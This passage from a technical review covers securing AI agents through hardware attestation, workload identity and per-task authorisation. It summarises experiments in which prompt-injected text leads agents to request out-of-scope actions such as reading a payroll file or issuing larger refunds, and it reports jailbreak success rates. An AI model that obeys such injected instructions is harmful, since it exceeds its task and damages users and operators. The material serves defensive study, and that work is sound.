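Kasselman and colleagues compare attestation to the identity checks a person goes through when opening an account. An organisation can choose among several kinds of evidence, or combine them where the risk is high. They differ in what they cover and in whom the relying party has to trust:

| Evidence | What it covers | Whom the relying party must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Whatever the organisation running the agent chooses to state | That organisation and its software |
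| Platform metadata | The machine, cloud account or cluster where the agent runs | The cloud provider or cluster administrators |
| Workload attestation | Properties of the running process, such as its account or container image | The platform, the machine's operating system and the service that issues identities |
| Measured boot | Hashes of the startup software and anything else the machine is set to measure | The makers of the security chip and firmware, and all the software measured |
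| Trusted execution environment | A hash of the code and configuration first loaded into a protected area | The processor's maker and the code inside the area |

An assertion can involve real checks and still be weak evidence. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a system in which a monitor confirms before each run that the agent's model and tools are approved and that its system prompt has the right hash. This would catch someone who edited the prompt but left the monitor alone. However, the monitor runs in the same process as the code it checks, so an attacker who controls that process can switch it off. The paper acknowledges that signing the output would add nothing, and that a full system would also measure the program file, container image and host.

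Platform metadata comes from outside the agent. For example, a cloud provider can give each virtual machine an identity document, which shows that a request comes from a particular machine in the retailer's account but not which program sent it.

### How SPIRE identifies a container

Workload attestation tries to identify the program. The best-known standard for the resulting identities is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, and SPIRE is software that issues them. A SPIFFE identity is a name for a workload. The workload proves its right to the name with an SVID, a signed document that is usually a short-lived certificate.

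SPIRE consists of a central server and a small program on every machine. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* calls this local program an "agent", though it is not an AI agent. If the refund agent runs on an Amazon virtual machine, in a container managed by Kubernetes (a system for running containers across many machines), it might get its identity as follows.

1. An administrator registers the identity "refund agent" with the SPIRE server and lists the properties a process must have to receive it. The list might include a particular Kubernetes service account, which is an account for software.
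2. The local SPIRE program starts up, obtains an identity document from Amazon and sends it to the server. The server asks Amazon whether the document is valid. If it is, the server issues the local program an identity of its own.
3. The server sends the local program the registrations for that machine only. The local program requests certificates for them, and the server signs these in advance.
4. The refund agent starts and asks the local program for an identity. It presents no password or key.
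5. The local program asks the operating system's kernel which process is calling. It then asks the kubelet, the Kubernetes program that manages containers on that machine, about the container to which the process belongs.
6. If the answers match the registered properties, the local program gives the refund agent its certificate. The agent can use this to authenticate itself to the authorisation server.

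This procedure solves the old problem of giving a program its first secret without storing another secret to protect it. Nobody has to put a password in the container, and the certificates expire quickly. Step 3 also limits the damage from a compromised machine, because the machine can obtain only the identities registered for it.

But none of these steps uses hardware evidence. Amazon confirms which virtual machine sent the request, and the kernel and the kubelet describe the process. An attacker who controls the kernel can make a malicious process look like the refund agent, and the local program will give it the certificate. SPIRE can also identify a machine by a key in a security chip. That is stronger proof of the machine's identity, but a key alone doesn't show what software the machine has loaded.

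The strength of the check also depends on the properties the administrator lists. According to a guide from Evertrust, SPIRE can read the hash of a container's image or of a program file, and if the administrator registers that hash, a different build can't get the identity. If the registration lists only a service account, any image running under that account will pass. The SPIRE code documentation on pkg.go.dev describes a setting that turns off the collection of container details, so a process can qualify on the properties of its pod, the group of containers it runs in.

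SPIRE identifies a single running process. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the identity of that process from the identity of the model, the identity of the configured agent (with its prompt and tools), and the authority a person has delegated to the agent. They write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". For example, a thousand containers could run the same configured agent, and SPIRE could tell them apart without examining their prompts.

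### Measured boot

A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a security component that can record what a machine loads as it starts. It keeps the record in a set of registers that software can't simply overwrite. To add a measurement *m* to a register holding *r*, the TPM joins the two values and hashes them:

r₁ = H(r₀ ‖ m₁)

r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ m₂)

The register's final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. If someone has altered the kernel, the bootloader measures the altered version before starting it. The kernel can then add further measurements, but it can't remove the bootloader's. When a verifier sends a nonce, the TPM signs the nonce and the register values with a key it holds. This signed statement is called a quote.

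Sokolov tested how a TPM quote might support the record of an agent's action. He stored a value representing the agent's model in one of the TPM's registers and added a hash of the action record to the data the TPM signed. The verifier accepted a fresh quote from the approved state. It detected a mismatch after the model's value was changed, and it rejected both an old quote and a forged action record attached to a genuine quote. The test used a software imitation of a TPM on one workstation, and the value in the register wasn't the hash of a real model. It therefore shows that the steps work together, but not whether they would withstand an attacker.

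The TPM held a value for the model only because Sokolov put it there. A TPM doesn't collect measurements itself, so other software must send them. Many organisations measure only the startup software, so someone could replace the agent or its model without changing any TPM register.

A TPM also can't show that software hasn't been compromised since it loaded. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the running kernel, the registers still hold the hashes of the original kernel. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites work by Kil and colleagues, who argued that attestation should cover how a program behaves while running as well as what the machine loaded at boot. And measured boot doesn't stop an administrator, or anyone else with full control of the operating system, from reading the agent's memory.

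### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that protects running code from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the area's memory and blocks other software from accessing it, including the host's operating system and the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how attestation works in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor hashes the code and configuration that it first loads into the TEE. When a relying party sends a nonce, the processor signs a report containing the nonce and the hash. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the manufacturer, so the relying party can check the report without trusting the cloud provider's staff or software.

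TEEs differ in how much they protect. Intel SGX protects selected parts of an application, while AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that existing software can run in a confidential virtual machine without developers splitting it up. This is convenient for an agent that depends on many libraries and tools, but it also puts an entire operating system inside the protected area, where any flaw could expose the agent.

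The relying party must also know that it is communicating with the TEE that produced the report. Otherwise an attacker could forward a genuine report from a sound machine and receive the confidential data on another. To prevent this, the code in the TEE can create a connection key and have the processor include the key's hash in the signed report. The relying party then sends data only over a connection that uses that key. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses the same feature to tie an agent's reply to a safety check that ran inside a TEE.

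Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), but an ordinary confidential virtual machine protects only the main processor's memory. Prompts and model weights therefore become exposed to the hypervisor once they reach the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode that extends the protected area to the GPU. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that combines this mode with SEV-SNP. The virtual machine and the GPU attest to each other and communicate over an encrypted channel.

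Omega also addresses a limitation of reports on a whole virtual machine, which are too coarse for agents. Such a report contains one measurement of the machine's image, so a relying party can't tell which agent, model or prompt is in use. Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine and uses the processor's privilege levels to isolate them from the software that supervises them. It measures the platform once, then measures each agent and its dependencies separately. A report can combine the stored platform measurement with those for a single agent, so Omega doesn't have to measure everything again each time an agent starts.

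Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) write in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that all these designs assume the hardware works as specified, the cryptography holds, the measured code is the code the relying party means to trust, and the verifier does its checks properly. The assumption about hardware is the most disputed. *Towards Decentralized Trust and Governance for SSI-Compliant EUDI Wallets* (2026) treats an attack on the chip as the only way for a host to get at protected data, but Forough and colleagues warn that timing and patterns of memory access can also leak it. Sokolov rightly notes that hardware attestation shifts trust to the manufacturer and the verifier but does not remove the need for it.

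### Keeping data and keys from the host

All the evidence so far concerns whether someone has changed the agent. A TEE also prevents the host from reading the agent's data, which a TPM does not do. An agent's memory may contain customer messages, order histories and the credentials for every service it uses. Ordinary encryption protects this information on disk and on the network, but a program has to decrypt it to work on it. Forough and colleagues explain that anyone who controls the hypervisor can then read it. They estimate that computing directly on encrypted data would take 100 to 10,000 times as much work, which rules it out for large models in interactive use.

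Attestation and confidentiality reinforce each other when an organisation uses attestation to decide who gets a key. The retailer could keep the payments credential encrypted and leave the decryption key with a separate key service. When the agent starts, its TEE sends the key service a report. The key service releases the key only if the measurement matches the approved agent, and sends it over a connection tied to that report. The lookalike agent would produce a different measurement, so it would not receive the key. Because the approved agent decrypts the credential inside the TEE, the host can't copy it from memory. *Towards Decentralized Trust and Governance for SSI-Compliant EUDI Wallets* describes a system of this kind for digital identity wallets.

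Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend TEEs first for the highest-risk agents, such as those that can reach sensitive data or work across several organisations. They also advise organisations to start with basic measures, including a register of agents and an owner for each one. An attestation report on an unregistered agent is of little use, because nobody has decided what that agent should be running.

The protection ends when the data leaves the TEE. The retailer's agent sends each customer's message to the company that hosts the language model, which can read the message no matter how well the retailer protects its own server. The message would stay confidential throughout only if the host also ran the model in a TEE that covers its GPUs, and the agent checked the host's attestation before sending anything.

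## The case for combining the two

People who favour both controls treat them as layers. Environment attestation is used to decide whether an agent gets an identity credential, and per-task authorisation then limits what the agent may do with that identity. Neither layer can replace the other, because verifying an agent's software doesn't establish which orders it may refund, and restricting permissions to a task doesn't detect other software posing as the agent.

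Supporters also think organisations can combine the controls with little new technology. Lombardo's *Assembly Required* argues that the industry had most of the necessary standards but nobody had shown how they fit together, which it calls an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap. Lombardo, who works at AWS, co-wrote the most detailed attempt to show this, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*.

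### The draft, layer by layer

Kasselman and colleagues define no new protocols in this draft. They arrange existing ones in a stack, which they call an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. Each layer relies on the ones below it, and an organisation can build the stack from one product or from several. In the July 2026 version, the layers are as follows, from the bottom up:

| Layer | What it provides | In the refund example |
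|---|---|---|
| Identifier | One stable name for the agent | "refund-agent", within the retailer's domain |
| Credentials | A cryptographic link between the name and a key | A short-lived token with the agent's name and public key |
| Provisioning | Issue and renewal of credentials, after a posture assessment | The retailer's identity service checks the server and the agent's software, then issues the token |
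| Authentication | Proof that the caller holds the key | The agent signs its request |
| Authorisation | Permission for particular access | Refund £40 on order 1187 |
| Monitoring, observability and remediation | Records of what happened, and changes to access while the agent works | The payments service logs the refund, and can stop accepting the agent's token if its server looks compromised |

Policy and compliance run alongside all six layers. Policy is the set of rules an organisation chooses, and compliance means checking that it follows them. The draft lets each organisation decide the content of both.

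An agent has exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as the identity exists, because permissions and logs refer to it. Its credentials change much more often, because each one expires and the agent's software renews it automatically. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping the private key in secure hardware where available, but don't require it.

Environment evidence enters the stack at provisioning, through the posture assessment.

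Programs can authenticate when they open a connection or each time they send a message. In mutual TLS, the usual method for connections, each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching key. But many companies route traffic through proxies that end one connection and open another, so the payments service would receive the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. Signing each message avoids this problem because the signature passes through the proxy with the message. But an eavesdropper could copy a signed message and send it again, so each message also needs a short expiry time and a named recipient, and services need to keep a record of the messages they have already accepted.

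The draft relies on OAuth for authorisation. If a request needs a person's approval, the authorisation server can send a notification to their phone. An agent may also show its own confirmation box, but Kasselman and colleagues say that a click there doesn't count as authorisation until the authorisation server has turned it into a grant. The rule is sensible because software under an attacker's control could report a click that never happened.

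Approval in the middle of a task is harder. With the existing notification protocol, the agent starts the approval process, but often only the service can determine whether an operation needs approval. Lombardo describes a newer proposal, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, in which the service starts the process. If the agent requested a £400 refund, the payments service could reply with a signed challenge. The agent would pass the challenge to the authorisation server, which would ask a person for approval. If the person approved, the agent would receive a token for that one transaction.

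The draft's logging rules cover both controls. For every decision, the log must identify the agent, user, resource and requested action, and include any posture assessment that influenced the outcome. An investigator could then see what the agent had permission to do and what the organisation knew about the agent's environment at the time.

### From attestation to posture

The March 2026 version of Kasselman and colleagues' draft had a separate attestation layer between credentials and provisioning, and said that attestation evidence "determines whether a credential is issued". The 1 June version moved this material into provisioning and replaced the term "attestation" with "posture". In the July text, posture signals "can influence" whether the agent gets a credential, and the draft requires no particular mechanism, evidence format or verifier. An organisation could therefore follow the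 draft without any signed evidence about its agents' software. The revision history lists the change but gives no reason for it.

The March version didn't require hardware evidence either. It stretched the term "attestation" to include an operator's unsigned assertions. "Posture assessment" is a more accurate name for such a mixture, but it makes attestation easier to overlook because the draft's diagram no longer shows an attestation layer.

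The June version also added the agent's "mission", the task or objective that a user, a system or another agent gives it. A mission is usually in ordinary language, and the refund agent's might be "refund £40 on order 1187". Before requesting access, the agent has to work out which resources and permissions the mission requires, but Kasselman and colleagues leave the method outside the draft's scope. This is a large omission because, if the model plans its own permissions after reading a customer's message, injected text could lead it to request too much, and only the authorisation server or the employee could refuse.

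### Adoption and criticism

The draft began as its authors' own proposal. They wanted it taken up by an IETF working group called Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), which Kasselman co-chairs. According to the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a 3 June meeting, the other chair told participants that they were discussing whether the problem suited the group, not whether to adopt the draft, and that the group had other documents to finish. The chairs' slides for the July meeting, the IETF's *Welcome and Chair Updates* (2026), still read "No call for adoption yet".

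The IETF's notes on the July meeting show several people in favour of adoption, including Nick Steele of OpenAI, a co-author of the draft. One participant opposed adoption at that stage, saying that the draft conflated definitions. By 9 September, the group had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption makes the text a starting point for the group's work, and the group can still change any of it before it becomes a published standard.

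The most thorough criticism came from a supporter, Yaron Sheffer, in a June review that Bu (2026) reproduced in a reply on the group's mailing list. Sheffer's main complaint was that the draft never explains when an agent needs both a workload identity and an OAuth token. If two programs belong to the same company and neither acts for a user, the receiving program can verify the caller's identity and apply its own rules without an authorisation server. Sheffer proposed treating this as a valid basic arrangement and adding OAuth when one party delegates authority to another. That seems right, and it limits the case for combining the controls. A nightly stock-counting agent that only reads one database may not need a task token, but an agent that spends money for an employee does.

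Sheffer also pointed out that the model works better for agents a company builds and runs itself than for those it rents. A retailer that buys its support agent from a vendor may have no way to inspect the agent's software, give it credentials or control when its identity ends. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts the framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform gives each agent an identifier that it never reassigns, and signs a grant that the agent exchanges for access tokens. The authorisation server establishes trust in the platform once, using the platform's published keys. This solves the problem of credentials, but unless the platform also shares attestation results, the retailer has to trust the platform about what each agent is running.

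### The £40 refund from start to finish

The refund example shows how the parts work together when nothing goes wrong. The sample contents below are simplified and use clock times, whereas real tokens give times in seconds.

**1. The retailer checks the evidence.** The agent starts at 9:55 in a trusted execution environment and creates a pair of keys. The processor signs a report that contains:

```
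nonce:            7f3a...   (the verifier's unpredictable value)
measurement:      c41e...   (hash of the agent's code and configuration)
debugging:        disabled
public key hash:  90bd...   (ties the report to the agent's key)
```

The verifier compares the measurement with the one from the team that built the agent. They match, and the verifier sends a signed result to the retailer's identity service.

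**2. The agent receives an identity.** The identity service issues a token that lasts 30 minutes:

```
{
  "iss": "retailer identity service",
  "sub": "refund-agent",
  "exp": "10:25",
  "cnf": "the agent's public key"
}
```

This token's four fields give the issuer, the subject, the expiry time and the key that the holder must prove it has, but none of them permits a refund.

**3. The employee approves the task.** At 10:00, the authorisation server asks the employee to approve a £40 refund on order 1187. The agent authenticates itself with its identity token and private key, and receives a task token:

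```
{
  "iss": "retailer authorisation server",
  "client_id": "refund-agent",
  "sub": "employee-52",
  "aud": "payments service",
  "exp": "10:05",
  "cnf": "fingerprint of the agent's public key",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "refund",
    "order": "1187",
    "amount": "40.00",
    "currency": "GBP"
  }]
}
```

The "aud" field, short for audience, names the only service that should accept the token. The agent needs another token that lets it read order 1187 from the orders service.

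**4. The agent signs its request.** The model proposes the refund, and the software around it prepares the message and uses the agent's private key to sign the destination, both tokens and a hash of the message body. Bu recommends putting the keys behind a separate component that can reject the model's requests, so that the model, which is the part of the agent most exposed to injected text, can't get arbitrary messages signed.

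**5. The payments service checks both tokens.** It confirms that:

- the identity service signed the identity token, the token is still valid, and its key matches the signature on the request;
- the authorisation server signed the task token for this service, the token is still valid, and it belongs to the same agent and key;
- the request is for £40 on order 1187, and nobody has already refunded it.

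If every check passes, the service pays the customer and logs the decision.

If someone had replaced a library before the agent started, the measurement in step 1 would not have matched. If the model had proposed a £400 refund, the payments service would have refused it in step 5.

Sheffer asked whether the identity token and the access token should have the same subject, a question the draft didn't answer. In this example they can't, because the identity token's subject is the agent, while the task token's subject is the employee and the agent appears there as the client. If the payments service required the two "sub" fields to match, it would block every refund that an agent attempted on someone's behalf.

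### Attestation as a condition for identity

The payments service in this example doesn't receive the hardware report. It relies on the identity service to check the report before issuing the token. This is the simplest way to combine the two controls, because only the identity service has to handle attestation. Every other service just verifies the token's signature and expiry time.

The disadvantage is that the check may be out of date by the time the token is used. Suppose an attacker alters the agent in memory at 9:56, a minute after the processor signed its report. The agent can keep its identity until 10:25. If the payments service checked only the task token, the agent could obtain one at 10:24 and use it until 10:29. Shorter lifetimes reduce how long an altered agent keeps its access, but renewal will detect the change only if the machine takes a new measurement that covers the altered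 memory.

### Attestation results inside a token

The authorisation server can also copy the attestation result into the task token. Kasselman and colleagues expect access tokens to carry such information. The refund agent's token might have a field recording that a verifier checked hardware evidence at 9:55. The payments service could then accept refunds of up to £50 from any agent with a valid identity, but require hardware evidence from the past ten minutes for larger refunds.

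This lets each service set its own standard, but each then needs rules for interpreting the result, which is still only as recent as the last check. Sheffer suggested that an agent doing high-risk work could include fresh attestation with each message. In June 2026, the document list of the IETF's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group included two related proposals. One would place attestation evidence inside identity tokens. The other, which Tirumaleswar Reddy presented at the July meeting, would add two headers to each web request, one for the evidence and one for the verifier's result.

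Attestation done when a connection opens stops at the proxy, a problem that Reddy's proposal and signed messages both address. One participant objected that the evidence must be tied to the session, and mentioned a known vulnerability of this type. Reddy answered that each request has a unique nonce. Another participant thought that linking evidence about a platform to a particular key would be very complex. The danger is again that genuine evidence from one machine could accompany a request from another.

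A result in a token can also look stronger than it is. The IETF (2026) has published an individual draft for ZTNP, a system that takes in signed statements about an agent's posture and issues permissions that OAuth systems can use. The issuer may have based a statement on hardware evidence, an automated scan, a human audit or a language model's assessment. Any of these methods can produce a validly signed statement, so a service that needs hardware evidence has to check the method as well as the signature.

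### Signals that end access early

Expiry times limit how long an organisation can be wrong about an agent, but they don't help it react. If the retailer learns at 10:02 that someone has broken into the agent's server, the task token remains valid for another three minutes and the identity token for another 23.

The Shared Signals Framework, a set of specifications from the OpenID Foundation, lets one system notify others when the security of an account or session changes. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes that should affect access already in progress, and its Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination profile covers problems with accounts. Kasselman and colleagues apply both profiles to agents. Any participant, including the agent, a tool or a service, may subscribe to events such as a revoked session, a higher risk level or a suspected replay of a token.

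In the refund example, the retailer's monitoring system would send a signal at 10:02. The authorisation server would stop issuing tokens to the agent, and the payments service would discard its earlier decisions about the agent. If the refund request arrived at 10:03, the payments service would refuse it, even though the token's signature was valid and the token had two minutes left before it expired. If the signal were less serious, the agent might only have to obtain a narrower token or have an employee approve its next refund.

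Under the draft, a service that receives such a signal must act without undue delay and stop using any tokens or decisions that the signal has made invalid. But subscribing is voluntary, and a service that doesn't subscribe and verifies tokens by signature alone will accept the agent until 10:05. A signal also can't reverse a refund that has already gone through. This method therefore suits a task that lasts hours better than one that takes two seconds.

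Someone also has to detect the change, and the existing signals were designed around people's accounts. Lombardo and three colleagues have proposed Workload Identity Security Events, an extension that adds events for software, such as a replaced credential, a loss of trust or a change in posture. A separate IETF draft sets out requirements for repeating attestation during long sessions, on the grounds that an agent's models, tools, policies and working context can change often and unpredictably. With both, a failed attestation at 10:02 could be the signal that ends the agent's access.

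### A broker that combines existing standards

Dantuluri and Sundi checked nine existing standards against eight requirements they drew up for agents: a traceable chain of authority back to a person, permissions that only become narrower, tokens tied to their holder, short lifetimes, automatic replacement of keys, prompt revocation, a tamper-evident log, and enforcement outside the model. They did this by reading the specifications.

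No standard met all eight requirements, but the identity and permission standards had complementary strengths. SPIFFE, the workload identity standard, ties credentials to their holder and replaces keys automatically, but it doesn't narrow permissions. Macaroons and Biscuit, the capability tokens, narrow permissions but don't replace keys. None of the nine standards fully provided revocation or a tamper-evident log. Dantuluri and Sundi didn't assess Shared Signals, which is partly meant for communicating revocations. They describe their ratings as judgements and invite readers to dispute them.

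The small broker described earlier, about 160 lines of Python, was written to fill the gaps. Each agent has a workload identity, and each token is tied to one. When an agent passes work to a helper, the broker issues the helper a narrower, short-lived token. It also checks every tool call and records the chain of authority. When it cancels a token, it cancels all tokens derived from it.

Dantuluri and Sundi compared the broker with the typical setup of one broad, shared bearer token. They tried four kinds of attack: tricking an agent into misusing its authority, replaying a stolen token, gaining extra permissions through injected text, and taking over a helper. All four succeeded against the typical setup, but the broker blocked them. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction from a token or using a token derived from a revoked one. It accepted none of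 200,000 forged tokens, but this result adds little evidence of security because random guesses have practically no chance of producing a valid cryptographic signature. Each authorisation check took about 2.6 microseconds, and each token exchange about 5.4.

One further attack did succeed, in which the attacker used a stolen token and presented the victim's workload identity. The researchers expected this result, and it is their paper's best evidence for combining the controls. A token tied to "refund-agent" protects the retailer only as well as the system that decides which programs may use that name.

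But the paper doesn't test that system. Dantuluri and Sundi assume that workload identities are genuine, and their broker doesn't do any attestation of its own. The results show that per-task authorisation can work well on top of a reliable identity, but they don't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to obtain a false one.

### A simulation of five layers

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* tests a broader combination of five layers, which it calls planes, for agents that work across organisations. Identity checks the agent's key, Trust checks its certificate, and Attestation checks its model, tools and system prompt. Policy then checks each tool call, and Accountability keeps a signed log.

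The researchers simulated eight organisations, each with a team of five agents, and used two of the organisations for the security tests. They ran 14 attacks on agents built with five language models. Each model faced five variations of every attack three times, which made 75 runs per attack in each configuration. A panel of other models judged the outcomes. With no defences, the system contained 43 per cent of attacks, because the models sometimes refused to cooperate. With every layer switched on, it contained 84 per cent. For the 11 attacks that the researchers evaluated the same way in every configuration, the figure rose from 40 to 80 per cent. The checks added about 174 microseconds to each request.

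The researchers switched on the layers one at a time, which shows what each of them contributes:

| Attack | Layer that addresses it | Attacks stopped before → after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | Identity | 20% → 100% |
| Stolen or forged certificate | Trust | 56% → 100% |
| Expired certificate | Trust | 54% → 100% |
| Request from a compromised partner organisation | Trust | 37% → 93% |
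| Substituted model | Attestation | 0% → 100% |
| Tool replaced with a poisoned version | Attestation | 81% → 100% |
| Altered system prompt | Attestation | 27% → 100% |

The last three rows support the view that identity checks and attestation do different jobs. Swapping an agent's model or editing its prompt doesn't change its key or certificate, so those attacks pass every identity check. The substituted model is the clearest case, since nothing stopped it in any run until the researchers added attestation.

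The 100 per cent figures are weak evidence of how well attestation would resist a capable attacker, because the simulated checks are unsigned comparisons that run in the same process as the agent. The open-source version of ATI uses Entity Attestation Tokens, but the results in the table come from the simulation.

ATI's authorisation is also less specific than a permission for one task. Its policy layer applies three general rules, which cover writing to another organisation's data, repeating transactions and reading records in bulk. These would catch an agent that tried to download the whole customer database, but not necessarily one that refunded the wrong order. Dantuluri and Sundi tested narrow permissions while taking identity for granted, and ATI tested checks on an agent's configuration alongside broad permissions. Neither experiment combined signed attestation with a permission for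 a single task, as the refund example does.

ATI also checks an agent's configuration only once, when a request first enters the group of organisations. If the agent hands the request to other agents, in a different office or organisation, nothing checks their models or prompts. The retailer's main agent could pass inspection and then hand order 1187 to a fraud-checking helper whose prompt has been altered. Under Kasselman and colleagues' design, the helper would need its own identity, and the retailer could require signed evidence before issuing or renewing that identity.

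## Which control limits the damage from a hijacked agent?

When injected text hijacks an agent, per-task authorisation can limit the damage but environment attestation can't. If the retailer's agent has permission to refund only £40 on order 1187 and injected text leads it to request £400 on somebody else's order, the payments service can refuse because the request falls outside that permission. Attestation would still pass, even if the verifier demanded a fresh report a second later, because the agent is running approved code on the right server.

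Measuring more of the agent wouldn't help, because nobody can record a reference value for a message a customer hasn't written yet. If the server hashed everything the agent read, every task would produce a new value, whether or not the message contained an attack.

*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes the same problem on the shared computing clusters that researchers use. A user who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. If injected text in the job's log leads the agent to read project B's files, the operating system records a permitted read by a permitted user. Authentication establishes whose account the agent is using, but not whether the action came from that person's request. File permissions let the agent open any file the account can, including files the task doesn't require. Logs list the agent's actions without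 showing whether they served the task or an attacker. The read would be a violation only if the debugging task had its own access limit, which clusters don't usually have. The paper argues a position and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much such a limit would help.

### The paired-replay experiment

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) provides the most direct test. Permission systems are hard to compare because language models are partly random. If a researcher runs an agent once with broad permissions and once with narrow ones, the model might request a deletion in the first run and a harmless read in the second, which would make the narrow permissions look safer by chance.

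Hagverdiyev avoided this by asking the model for its decision only once. The agent received a task and fetched the content it needed, which contained an injected instruction. The model then proposed its next request. Hagverdiyev froze that request, reset the tools to the same starting state and submitted the identical request under four conditions:

- a broad bearer token, which was genuine and unexpired but didn't restrict actions or resources;
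- a scoped token, which listed the permitted actions and resources;
- a scoped token that was also sender-constrained;
- a scoped token checked by Open Policy Agent, a separate policy engine.

The 128 scenarios were split evenly among files, calendars, email and payments. The injected instructions aimed to destroy data, disclose it, cause an outside effect such as sending an email, or gain more authority. Each of five small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, was run on every scenario ten times. This produced 6,374 valid decisions made after the models had read the injected text.

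| Model | Requests outside the task's permissions | Carried out with the broad token | Share of valid decisions | Carried out under any scoped condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 37.8% | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 35.5% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 10.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 8.9% | 0 |

In total, the models made 2,054 requests outside their permissions. The tools carried out 1,649 of them with the broad token and none under the scoped conditions. The other 405 failed even with the broad token, for example because the model asked for a calendar under a name the service didn't recognise, so they don't count as requests that the scoped tokens stopped.

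In one scenario, the task was to summarise an inventory file, but injected text led the model to request the payroll file instead. Both requests are reads, so a permission that named only the operator, "read files", would have allowed the payroll request. The scoped token also named the inventory file, so it blocked that request.

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because Hagverdiyev wrote the list of permitted actions and resources for each task, and the service refused everything else. Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a correctly working check should produce zeros. The broad-token column is more informative because it shows how often a small model's bad decision becomes a harmful action when nothing blocks it. The scoped conditions didn't make the models any less likely to follow an attacker.

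The sender constraint and the policy engine also failed to prevent any harm that the plain scoped token had allowed. This is expected, because a hijacked agent holds its own private key and can prove possession of it.

### After a refusal

A refusal is only useful if the agent can carry on. Hagverdiyev told the model about each refusal and let it make one more decision. With the plain scoped token, the share of refusals that led to a safe next step ranged from 53.9 per cent for Mistral to 100 per cent for Qwen3. No second decision caused harm under any scoped condition.

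But a "safe next step" could be a permitted request or no request at all, so an agent that gave up after the refusal counted as a success. Nobody checked whether the user got the summary or calendar listing they had asked for. The scoped conditions refused none of the 2,463 permitted requests the models made after reading the injected text. This is encouraging, but an organisation whose lists are less exact than Hagverdiyev's shouldn't expect the same result.

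The median time for a request and its response varied by model, from 2.00 to 2.10 milliseconds with the broad token, 1.85 to 2.03 with the scoped token, 1.31 to 1.76 with the sender-constrained token and 14.41 to 24.42 with the policy engine. The service refused many requests under the scoped conditions, and refusing a request involves different work from carrying it out, so the lower times don't show that extra checks save time. The service also checked the scope before the proof of possession, so out-of-scope requests skipped the cryptography. Even the slowest median is short compared with the seconds that a language model often takes to respond.

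### Other tasks and stronger models

Hagverdiyev also tried six tasks from AgentDojo, the collection used to test AgentCap, with Llama 3.2 3B. Across 24 attacked runs for each condition, AgentDojo's own scoring recorded 11 successful attacks with the broad token and none with a scoped one. The agent completed the user's task in 5 of the attacked runs with the broad token and 6 with a scoped one. Without an attack, it completed only 9 of 24 under either condition. About a third of all runs ended because the model produced an invalid request, and in the refund task the agent never reached the injected text. These runs add a second environment, but there were too few of them, and the agent failed too often, to add much confidence.

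Two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, made no out-of-scope requests in 253 and 234 valid decisions, respectively. The permissions had nothing to block, so the experiment can't show how well they would work with these models. It suggests that simple injected instructions, the only kind Hagverdiyev used, are a weak attack on a strong model.

More determined attackers still succeed sometimes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on a set of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan chose from public competitions because they worked on many models. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 on a single attempt in 0.1 per cent of cases and within 15 attempts in 1.0 per cent. The 15-attempt figure was 9.2 per cent for the best model from another developer and between 24 and 53 per cent for most others. These rates depend heavily on the attacks chosen.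 Opus 5's rate was 2.0 per cent in the figures published with that model, but 4.8 per cent on this larger set.

Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred when the model was operating a computer through its screen. The 15-attempt success rate was 4.1 per cent in that setting and 0.0 per cent for tool calls. A gateway enforcing per-task authorisation can check a tool call because the call names an action, whereas a click specifies only a position on the screen. The remaining risk is therefore greatest where the gateway has the least information, although a service that receives the resulting request can still check it.

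### Harm within the permitted scope

A scoped permission can't stop an attacker from doing something it allows. Hagverdiyev's tokens listed action-resource pairs. For the refund, such a token would list "refund" and "order 1187" but wouldn't limit the amount, the account that receives the money or the number of refunds. In an early pilot, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice, and its static permission covered both. The main experiment excluded this type of harm by design.

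Commercial examples have similar gaps. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the rules that control agents' tools on Amazon's platform, includes a sample policy that lets a user called John process any refund below $500. The policy checks the user, the action and the amount, but not the order. If John asked for one $40 refund, a hijacked agent could issue $499 refunds on one order after another without breaking the policy. Stopping this would take another control, such as a running total kept outside the policy.

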